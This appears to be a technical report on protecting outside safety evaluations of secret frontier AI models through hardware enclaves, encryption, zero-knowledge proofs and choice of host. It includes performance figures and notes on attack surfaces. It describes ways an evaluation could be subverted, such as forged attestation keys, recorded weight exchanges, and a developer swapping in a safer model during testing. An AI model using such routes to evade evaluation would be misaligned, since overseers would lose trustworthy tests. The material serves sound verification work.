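On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so better programming won't remove them. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, are unaffected. These standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch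 their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws their models found, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. On 2 December, a statement by three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but a notice issued the same day by the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

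For enclaves, the most important unknown is whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, which underlie many digital signatures. AMD's chips sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys, according to Shen and Qin. The joint statement doesn't say whether elliptic curves are affected, as The Rupture Brief notes in discussing Bitcoin, which also depends on them. The statement also doesn't say whether an attacker could recover a private key outright or how much computing power that would take.

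If someone could calculate private keys from public ones, the worst target would be the chip maker's root key, which is used to certify all the others. An attacker with that key could sign a valid attestation report for a chip that doesn't exist, without tampering with any hardware or entering a data centre. A list of approved chip identifiers would help only if the attacker couldn't also forge the signatures on the list.

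The other danger is to the encrypted channel that carries the key for the weights. An attacker could record today's exchange, copy the encrypted weight file and decrypt both after learning how to break the channel. Replacing the encryption first makes sense because a recorded exchange stays vulnerable indefinitely, while forged signatures only work against developers who still accept them.

Developers could already use a post-quantum method for the public key in the report, because the software in the enclave creates that key. Only Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can replace the chip's own signature, and the two AI companies' deadline of early 2027 doesn't bind them. On older hardware, an update may not be enough. According to Shen and Qin, the first program that AMD's security processor runs can't be changed once the chip leaves the factory. That program checks the signatures on everything loaded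 after it, so if the check relied on a broken algorithm, the owner would probably have to replace the processor.

Post-quantum algorithms can still have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. It also reported a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that Intel's processors use to encrypt enclave memory. Neither result affected any system in use. Before committing weights to an enclave for several years, a developer should find out from the chip maker when post-quantum attestation will be available, which algorithm it will use, and whether existing chips can run it.

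## Cryptographic methods that do not depend on a trusted chip

Three kinds of cryptography let people compute with secrets without relying on a key inside an Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chip. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation let a developer's model answer an evaluator's questions while each side keeps its own secret. Zero-knowledge proofs hide only the weights, but they show which model gave the answer. All three require much more computation than an enclave, though proofs came to require far less in 2026.

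### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on numbers that another party has encrypted. In a toy version, far too small to be secure, the evaluator's secret key is 100,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the evaluator adds a random multiple of 100, called noise, and a random multiple of the key. The number 3 might become 3 + 100 + 2 × 100,003 = 200,109, and 4 might become 4 + 200 + 5 × 100,003 = 500,219. The developer, who doesn't know the key, multiplies these and gets 100,098,323,871. The evaluator divides that by the key, finds a remainder of 21,012, and reads the product, 12, from the last two digits.

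The noise grows with each multiplication. If the developer multiplied by the encrypted 4 again, the noise would exceed the key and the evaluator would read 22 instead of 48. Practical schemes have to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers to reduce the noise. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow, and a language model would need it often because it does a great many multiplications in a row.

In an outside evaluation, the developer would run its model on encrypted questions and return encrypted answers. Even if the developer logged everything, it would learn nothing about the questions, and the weights would stay on its own machines. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the right model, because encryption doesn't stop the developer from substituting a safer one.

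Encryption also makes the data much bigger. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, an encrypted block of 32,768 values takes up about 29 MB at full size, or roughly 880 bytes per value. A model normally needs one or two bytes per value. If an outside company hosted the test, the developer would have to encrypt the weights too, and a trillion of them would take up nearly 900 TB at that rate.

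The largest model *Cachemir* covers is Llama-3-8B, on an A100 GPU, and its total running times are estimates that combine measurements of separate parts. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their open-source system, Themis, to run all 32 layers of the same model on one H100 with an input of 128 tokens (about 100 words). Llama-3-8B is less than a hundredth the size of a model with a trillion weights. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads such work over several GPUs, which should help with larger models. For now, homomorphic encryption suits short questions to small models, while many safety tests involve long conversations with large ones.

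### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, the participants split their secrets into random-looking shares and calculate with the shares. Suppose the developer has a weight of 6, the evaluator has an input of 7, and they want the product without showing each other their numbers.

They start with three random numbers, a = 9, b = 4 and c = ab = 36. Each side holds one share of each number, and the two shares add up to it, so neither side knows the numbers themselves. The two sides then reveal 6 − a = −3 and 7 − b = 3. The developer can't work out the 7 without knowing b, and the evaluator can't work out the 6 without knowing a. The product is

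c + (−3)b + 3a + (−3)(3) = 36 − 12 + 27 − 9 = 42.

Each side calculates its own share of this sum. In a real model, the two sides would keep the 42 in shares and use it in the next step. If they revealed it here, the developer could divide by 6 and find the evaluator's number, so multi-party computation needs limits on its output just as an enclave does.

Like homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation hides the evaluator's questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. However, both sides normally have to follow the same published steps, which reveal the model's architecture. The method also doesn't check that the developer entered the weights of the model it sells. Simpler protocols assume that everyone follows the rules. If other organisations hold some of the shares into which the data is split, the two sides must trust them not to combine those shares.

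Much of the overhead comes from communication, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Distance alone can make communication slow. A message takes at least 43 milliseconds to travel the 8,600 kilometres between London and San Francisco by optical fibre. If a 64-layer model needed ten exchanges per layer, the messages would add about 28 seconds to every token. Putting both sides' computers in one building would remove most of that delay, but each side would have to trust the building's owner not to tamper with its machine.

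### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

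For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one exact set of weights. It then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Random checks make verifying a proof take much less computation than the original calculation. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes about 550 billion multiplications, but anyone with both matrices and the claimed answer can test the answer on a random list of numbers using about 200 million multiplications. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check on numbers the verifier never sees.

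A zero-knowledge proof shows which model gave the answer without revealing the weights to the evaluator. It does not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to see them to run the model and build the proof. Whoever runs the proving software can read the weights, so the developer can't hand that step to a host it doesn't trust.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the leading system, on 2 November. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that the system needs one H100 GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,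 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

Another new system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now it suits only open models. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in cryptocurrency often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short, so a developer with secret weights should check whether a system's proofs are actually zero-knowledge.

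*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) give figures for smaller models.

| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 221 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 23 milliseconds |
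| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 seconds, plus the commitment | 255 milliseconds |
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds, without a GPU | 6.5 seconds |

A year earlier, *DiFR* (2025) had called such proofs impractical, citing a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. FlashProve's time per token is roughly 300,000 times shorter, on a much larger model. The comparison is a little unfair, because FlashProve's figure is averaged over all the tokens in a batch of requests. A single request takes about a minute.

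Proofs still add far more overhead than enclaves. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at less than 5%.

That difference would be prohibitive for a company that had to prove every reply it sent to customers, but it matters much less for an evaluation. FlashProve could process 2,000 conversations of 1,024 tokens each in about five hours on one GPU. With Sable, 500 requests of 4,096 tokens each would cost $32. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit is a bigger obstacle for evaluators, because tests of agents on long tasks won't fit within it.

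### Proving which model an evaluator tested

To show that it sells the same model an evaluator tested, a developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the model before the test and attach proofs to the test replies. After release, customers could demand proofs for a random selection of past replies. If the developer used a different model for 10% of replies, demanding proofs for 50 random replies would have a 99.5% chance of catching the substitution. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7–9% to the GPU cost, about as much as an enclave adds.

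The main difficulty is that proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while developers normally run models with rounded decimals. The rounding varies with the hardware and the number of customers sharing it, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick and the usual version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of the Qwen model, the figure is 13.7%. An honest developer could therefore be unable to prove that a reply is genuine.

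A developer could avoid this by selling the whole-number version. Solberg's software for serving one generated text at 79% of the speed of a common eight-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. The loss of quality may also be acceptable, since two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their usual scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. But the developer would have to change its main product to make it provable, and the evaluator would have to test the changed version.

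*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the ordinary version instead. (Song is an independent researcher, despite the similar name.) The developer runs its model as usual, records the calculation, and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within a rounding tolerance. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts, which can change a model's behaviour as much as some retraining. It doesn't yet cover separate safety filters.

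Song's default settings would still allow a developer to skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The faster version of the prototype took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret. Song's method addresses the right problem but is much less mature than FlashProve.

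Evaluators who don't need the weights to stay secret can use checks that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes about 12 milliseconds to verify on a seven-billion-parameter model, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to produce a proof. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and activations, so a developer with a closed model could hardly allow many of them.

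Even a flawless proof protocol depends on the software that implements it. The FlashProve team verified its protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the working code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs, and a mistake in it could leak weights.

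### Whether cryptography could replace enclaves

Song argues against relying on enclaves because they shift trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and because this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The attacks of 2025 make this a strong argument. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and Anthropic says it would withstand quantum computers, so it may also be more secure against them than chip signatures based on elliptic curves.

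In their March 2025 position paper, Bucknall and colleagues compared the technical options with a simpler one, a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone to trust. The researchers found that work on zero-knowledge audits had protected only the model's owner, and they knew of no work aimed at guaranteeing that a developer doesn't log an evaluator's questions. The GPT-2 pilot, which relied on hardware, came closest to protecting both sides, but it ran only a benchmark and showed the evaluator the model's architecture.

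The comparison is qualitative and gives no cost figures, and both technologies have since improved. The Gemini pilots hid the architecture, and FlashProve made proofs practical for a model of 400 billion parameters. But the developer still sees every question with FlashProve, so it doesn't solve the mutual privacy problem. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation could help with that problem, but at a much smaller scale.

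Cryptography could therefore plausibly replace enclaves for only some uses. A developer that runs its own model could use proofs instead of attestation to show which weights it used. An evaluator with secret questions for a large model still needs an enclave, an intermediary or a promise of confidentiality. An enclave and a proof could also be used together. The enclave would hide the questions, and the proof would identify the model even if someone had stolen the chip's signing key.

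*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different combination. The developer runs or fine-tunes the model on ordinary machines and gives the client hashes of the intermediate results. The client later picks some blocks of layers at random, and an enclave recalculates their results and reports whether they match the hashes. The enclave holds only a small part of the model at a time, so an ordinary processor's enclave is enough. The method still depends on trusting the chip maker, and the developer still sees the client's data.

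### Studying internals under encryption

Open-ended research on a model's internals is much harder to do this way. In the earlier example, a researcher ran 40 experiments on test awareness, choosing each one after seeing the previous result. A proof system can handle only operations that someone has already translated into its mathematics. Solberg had to add new components just to move from one generation of Qwen models to the next, and a researcher with a new way of altering activations might have to do the same before running any experiments.

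Homomorphic encryption would prevent anyone from reviewing results before they left the developer. The developer would calculate activations in encrypted form, which it couldn't read, and send them to the evaluator, who holds the key. It would have to rely on limiting the size of the results and the calculations it agreed to run. An evaluator could still use precise activations to reconstruct weights.

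Retraining is even harder. Jin and colleagues cite a proof system for training that handles only adapters. Their own method covers full fine-tuning, but it requires an enclave.

A fixed probe is the most promising exception. Scoring one token with a probe adds about 8,000 multiplications to the billions the model already does. In principle, a developer could prove a committed model's average score for test awareness on a given set of texts without releasing any activations. The evaluator would have to show the developer the probe and the texts, and someone would first have to check that the probe still works on the whole-number version of the model.

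## Running frontier-scale models inside confidential computing

Enclaves slow a language model far less than cryptographic proofs do, but published figures for the slowdown range from under 1% to more than 100%. Most of that variation comes from differences in software and workload. The GPU computes at nearly full speed in confidential mode, and almost all the delay comes from moving data into and out of it.

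### Where the time goes

A GPU depends on the CPU for instructions, and writing one token can take hundreds of them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending each instruction takes about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. Most serving software avoids much of this delay with a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole sequence that the CPU can replay with one instruction. In a test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a recording, but only 4% longer with one.

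Copying data through the encrypted staging area is slower too, because roughly one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. On an H200, the speed of copying from the GPU to the CPU fell from 55 GB/s to about 10 GB/s, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). The slowdown has little effect while a model generates text, because the weights are already on the GPU and each new token is only a few bytes.

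Waiting for a copy to finish can reduce throughput much more than the copying itself. Serving software normally prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for that copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid lost 34–39% of throughput on an eight-billion-parameter model with unmodified software. After they moved the wait to a separate worker thread and made a few other changes, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was under 1% for most loads.

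Changing one software setting can recover much of the speed lost to confidential computing. In one test in *The Serialized Bridge*, a B300 GPU produced 4,522 tokens per second without confidential computing and 3,550 with it. Preventing the software from overlapping its steps raised the second figure to 4,104, which cut the loss from 21% to 9%.

### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain's test with vllm-lens comes closest to measuring how interpretability research on a frontier-sized model performs in an enclave. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode slowed ordinary serving by 6.7% and the vllm-lens run by 33.4%, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform.

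The difference arises because vllm-lens reads activations with hooks, small pieces of Python that copy them out as each layer runs. Replaying a recording doesn't run the hooks, so vllm-lens turns the recording off. The CPU then has to issue every instruction separately, incurring the extra overhead each time.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for each set-up. These seem to come from a different model, since the percentages don't match those for GLM-5.1.

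| Set-up | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recording causes nearly all the extra running time, and the hooks add very little. The table also shows that vllm-lens slows the model much more than the enclave does. Switching to vllm-lens made the run 3.5 times as long even without encryption, so a researcher on an unprotected machine would see the same slowdown.

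A better tool would reduce both drawbacks. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers a researcher wants to study. A researcher who needs one layer out of 64 could then run most of the model from the recording.

Copying the activations out of the GPU should not be a serious obstacle. In the earlier example of a 64-layer model, the activations for a million tokens took up about 1 TB. At 10 GB/s, copying them to the CPU's protected memory would take under two minutes, compared with about 20 seconds without confidential computing. The tool would have to copy them in large blocks, since each copy adds a fixed overhead.

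The test is weaker evidence about security because the H200, like the H100, doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs, so activations crossed them unprotected. A developer worried about someone tapping the hardware would want the test repeated on newer chips.

### Why published figures disagree

The figure of under 5% that Trask and colleagues use for the Gemini pilots dates from 2023. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives newer results for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs. Throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, so the loss exceeded 5% under some loads even though NVIDIA ran the tests itself, with software it had already adapted to confidential mode.

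*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for serving models privately, tested with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Intel's TDX and one H100. The median wait for the first token was 6.7% longer, and the median generation speed after that was 3.8% lower. With a single 32-token prompt, the first token took 28.9% longer because the GPU had little work to do. With the largest batch of long prompts, the difference was under 1%.

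Other tests on single GPUs found the same pattern. *EnclaveX* (2026) ran a similar Llama model on an H200 and found that the penalty shrank as batches and prompts grew. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model reading about 8,000 tokens. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two models and advised operators to measure the penalty on their own model instead of assuming a fixed percentage.

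Confidential computing causes the largest slowdowns when large models run on software that hasn't been adapted for it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a successor to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, on eight B300s with the standard version of vLLM, a popular serving program. With confidential computing on, each token took 118% longer when the model handled one short request at a time, and 49% longer when it handled 32 long requests at once.

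| Test | Model and hardware | Software and load | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Language models, H100 | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% lower throughput |
| *OpenPcc* | 8 billion parameters, one H100 | Prompts of 32–1,024 tokens | 3.8% lower writing speed (median) |
| NVIDIA | 397 billion, B300s | Adapted; 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
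| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion, eight B200s | Adapted; replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion, eight B200s | Adapted; replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% lower throughput |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | 26–35 billion, one B300 | Default settings; many requests at once | 13–28% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | Not adapted; 1–32 requests at once | 49–118% more time per token |

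All the tests in the table on models above 100 billion parameters come from companies that sell the chips or enclave services. These companies have an interest in reporting low figures, but Verma and Drean published some very unflattering figures for technology their own company sells, which makes their account more credible. The main thing missing is an independent test of a frontier-sized model.

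An evaluator with thousands of prepared prompts can send them in large batches and should get close to the low figures if the software is adapted. A red-teamer chatting with the model would be nearer the 118% case, but a model that normally generates 100 tokens a second would still generate about 46, faster than anyone can read. Probe studies that feed existing texts to the model and generate almost nothing are a harder case. Asad and Grunseid found that short replies increase the overhead of confidential mode on several GPUs, because most of the traffic between the GPUs occurs while the model processes the prompt.

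Even a 33% slowdown from confidential mode would cost little compared with researchers' pay. If an interpretability study needs eight GPUs for 30 hours at $4 per GPU-hour, the slowdown would add 10 hours and $320, which is less than many researchers earn in a day.

### Eight GPUs in one machine

GPUs that share a large model exchange partial results many times per token. Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) encrypt these exchanges. Verma and Drean found that large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed, but every exchange took an extra 10–15 microseconds.

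The older H200, which doesn't encrypt the links, had nearly the same fixed delay. Verma and Drean therefore attribute the delay to set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware rather than to encryption. Asad and Grunseid, however, attribute the overhead on several GPUs to encrypted traffic. If the firmware causes the delay, faster encryption would do little to reduce it.

On Blackwell, the switch that connects the GPUs can normally add up their partial results. Confidential mode also prevents this, because the switch sits outside the protected area and can't read the data. The GPUs have to do the adding themselves and send more traffic. This is better for security, since the switch no longer needs to be trusted with the data, but it helps explain why newer chips often have the larger slowdown.

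Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic. Asad and Grunseid cut the loss on their 229-billion-parameter model from about 3% to 1.5% by splitting it across four GPUs instead of eight, and kept 94% of the speed. A trillion-weight model needs more than four B200s at one byte per weight, but it would fit on four at four bits.

Loading the weights is slow only if the software is inefficient. In *The Serialized Bridge*, a 59-gibibyte model took 287 seconds to load with the default method and 8.4 seconds with one that used several protected channels at once. At those rates, a terabyte would take about 75 minutes with the default method and a little over two minutes with the faster one. Even 75 minutes is tolerable for a test that lasts weeks, although it would be a nuisance if the enclave had to restart often.

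### Tuning secret code without a debugger

The low figures depend on someone adapting the serving software. This can be a small job when the software is public. The worker-thread change in *The Serialized Bridge*, for example, took about 30 lines of code. But developers often use their own software, as Google did in the Gemini pilots, and an evaluator can't adapt code it isn't allowed to see. The developer would have to make the changes before the two sides approve the program, because any later improvement changes the hash and requires another approval.

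Diagnosing problems is harder inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and counters so that nobody can use them to spy on the program. NVIDIA's profiling tool still starts but can't record GPU activity. Asad and Grunseid found that one of the GPU's standard timers could return negative durations.

Earlier work had left one GPU in a bad state. It showed full utilization while running slowly, which made the performance loss appear to be 16% when it was really 2%. Rebooting fixed the problem, but a team that didn't know this could waste days on it when running a confidential model.

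The team should first rehearse on the same hardware with an open or mock model and the debugging features turned on. The developer should send the real weights only after the team has turned those features off. The rehearsal adds engineering time but doesn't prevent the research, and it can take place before a new model is ready.

### Fine-tuning and gradients

Training sends more traffic between GPUs than answering questions does, so its costs need separate figures.

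| Test | Model and hardware | Type of training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion, eight H200s | Adapter | 32.3% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4, 31 billion, eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, eight B300s | Adapter | 29.7% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% lower throughput |
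| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion, eight B200s | All weights, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion, eight B200s | All weights, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |

Adapter training slows down more because each step involves less calculation but almost as many instructions and exchanges. A 32.3% drop in throughput means the same job takes 48% longer, so ten hours of adapter training would become nearly 15, which for most evaluators only adds cost.

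The slowdown can be much worse. *GPU Confidential Computing*, by the blogger mohakchugh, cites a 2025 study in which training across several GPUs was up to 41 times slower. The figures in the table show that this isn't inevitable, but they come from models of at most 70 billion parameters.

Memory is a bigger problem than speed for full fine-tuning. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, which hold the weight itself, its gradient and several running totals. A trillion weights would need 16 TB. A machine with eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable GPU memory, so the job would take at least 11 machines, not counting memory for the training examples.

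Training an adapter takes far less memory. The adapters in the earlier example have 67 million numbers, which take up about 1 GB during training, while the original weights stay fixed. One machine could therefore plausibly train an adapter for a trillion-weight model, which would be enough for many tests of whether fine-tuning removes safeguards.

Gradients with respect to the input also leave the weights fixed, so they avoid most of the extra memory. The calculation runs backwards through the whole model and requires a lot of GPU arithmetic, which confidential mode barely slows. However, none of these benchmarks measured input gradients separately. Serving programs such as vLLM are built to produce text, so researchers would probably have to use training software instead.

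### Beyond one machine

The limit of eight Blackwell GPUs per confidential virtual machine is becoming too low. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Even at four bits per weight, its file is 1.54 TB, which is too big for eight B200s. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, could hold that file but not a version with eight bits per weight.

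In large clusters, a GPU normally sends data straight to the network card, which passes it to a GPU in another machine. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this route. The data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other machine's CPU and on to that machine's GPU, with slow encrypted copying at both ends. They didn't measure how much this slows the transfer.

The detour may be acceptable for answering questions. If a model with a width of 8,192 had its layers split evenly between two machines, it would send only about 16 KB between them for each token. Even a very slow 10 MB/s connection could carry about 600 tokens a second. Answers to long prompts would take longer to start, since sending the data for 100,000 tokens would take nearly three minutes at that speed, but a faster connection would fix this.

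Full fine-tuning, by contrast, requires the machines to exchange large amounts of data at every step. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning of K3 puts extraordinary stress on training, communication and storage systems, even without enclaves. With the fast route for this data blocked, full fine-tuning of a frontier model in enclaves isn't practical on current Blackwell machines.

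An industry standard called TDISP would let a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the staging area. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make the fast route usable again once chips, cards and drivers all support it. NVIDIA has announced confidential computing for whole racks of its newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but none of the benchmarks here covers them.

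Attesting many devices takes little time. In *OpenPcc*, attesting a machine with one GPU took about two seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start, and users could then rely on the result for several minutes. At 3.3 seconds each, attesting 88 GPUs one after another would take about five minutes. It is harder to ensure that every machine belongs to the approved group and sends data only to other machines in it. The developer could limit the damage from one bad machine by giving each machine the key to only its own share of the weights.

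Attestation also leaves a gap, even within one machine. A program on the host decides how the switch connects the GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* points out that a user can't verify that program or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, so the gap probably threatens reliability more than secrecy. But developers can't yet get proof of the whole set-up. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the hardware ready for production, which is therefore fair for one machine but too generous for a cluster.

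### Chips other than NVIDIA's

Many frontier models don't run only on NVIDIA chips. Google uses its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from several companies. After an industry workshop in October 2025, the blogger elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing.

Google has a private service that combines TPUs with AMD's confidential virtual machines. *OpenPcc* describes the service's attestation as proprietary and notes that Google has published neither the code nor the finished programs. That may satisfy Google's own customers, but an evaluator trying to keep test questions from Google would have to take Google's word for both the chip and the software.

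A developer can avoid the problem by moving its model to NVIDIA hardware, as Google did for the Gemini pilots. But moving a model much larger than Flash-Lite would mean rewriting and tuning software the developer had built for its own chips, then checking that the moved model still behaves like the one customers use.

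## Who should host the enclave and who should run it

If a developer keeps a model on its own machines, the weights never leave, and the hardware enclave mainly protects the evaluator's test questions from the developer. Google hosted the Gemini pilots this way. If the model runs on anyone else's machines, the enclave also has to protect the weights from the owners of those machines.

If someone breaks an enclave at the developer's data centre, the evaluator may lose a set of questions and have to write new ones, but if the enclave is anywhere else, the developer may lose control of its weights for good. Researchers have defeated current chips cheaply, so this difference is a strong argument for letting the developer host.

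*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, similarly cautions that hardware attestation is probably not enough by itself when a state-level adversary controls the data centre.

### Five possible hosts

| Host | Who holds the machines with the weights | Who could spy or obstruct | Likely payer for GPUs | Researchers likely to get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
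| Developer | The developer | The developer could try to read the tests, or slow or stop the work | Developer | People the developer accepts |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company | Cloud staff could attack either side's secrets; whoever controls the account could stop the work | Account holder | People the account holder accepts |
| Government institute | The institute | Its staff could try to copy the weights; the government could block publication | Taxpayers | Government staff and cleared contractors |
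| Neutral non-profit | The non-profit, or a cloud company it rents from | Its staff could try to steal from either side; donors could press for particular results | Donors or users | Accredited evaluators and academics |
| National research facility | The facility | Its staff could attack either side's secrets; other projects could delay the work | Taxpayers | Mostly academics in that country |

The developer has a practical advantage as host because it already has the machines and software to run the model. Any other host would need suitable hardware for each developer's model and a way to run the developer's secret code, which may be written for different chips.

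The evaluator's main worry is that the developer can open its own servers. The workshop account suggests enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras for much the same purpose. An outside body could hold the only key to a sealed cage in the developer's data centre, so that the developer couldn't open it without leaving evidence. The developer would control the network cable leaving the cage, which would stop the researchers from sending weights through it. This arrangement would be worth the trouble mainly for classified or very hazardous questions.

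Anthropic already relies on its commercial cloud providers for physical security, so running an evaluation in the same data centres would give no new company access to the hardware. But a cloud company may have a stake in the result. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The evaluator should hold the cloud account, or at least have a contract that forbids the developer from closing it during a test.

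A government institute is the natural host for classified questions. But a developer might reasonably fear that the government, especially a foreign one, would want the weights for its own purposes. Access would also depend on the institute's priorities. The mandate of the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was refocused on national security in 2025, as Hurel and colleagues note, so a researcher studying how models flatter their users might struggle to get a place there.

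A non-profit could be more neutral, but it would probably have less money for guards and security engineers than a large cloud company. If the non-profit hosted several developers' models, one break-in could expose all of them. Renting machines from a cloud company would improve physical security, but developers would then have to trust both organisations.

National research facilities could admit the most academics. In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing time and other resources. The plans included NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, for research that needs privacy and security protections. Such a facility might already have rules for admitting people and checking results that an enclave could use, but frontier weights would attract much more determined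 thieves than most research data.

A better use for a national facility would be to offer open models through the same interface that developers use for their secret ones. Researchers could test their methods and show that they follow the rules before applying to work on a secret model. The facility might also host models that developers have retired, so others could repeat old studies. The retired models' weights would be less valuable to a thief, though they could still reveal design secrets.

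### Money and liability

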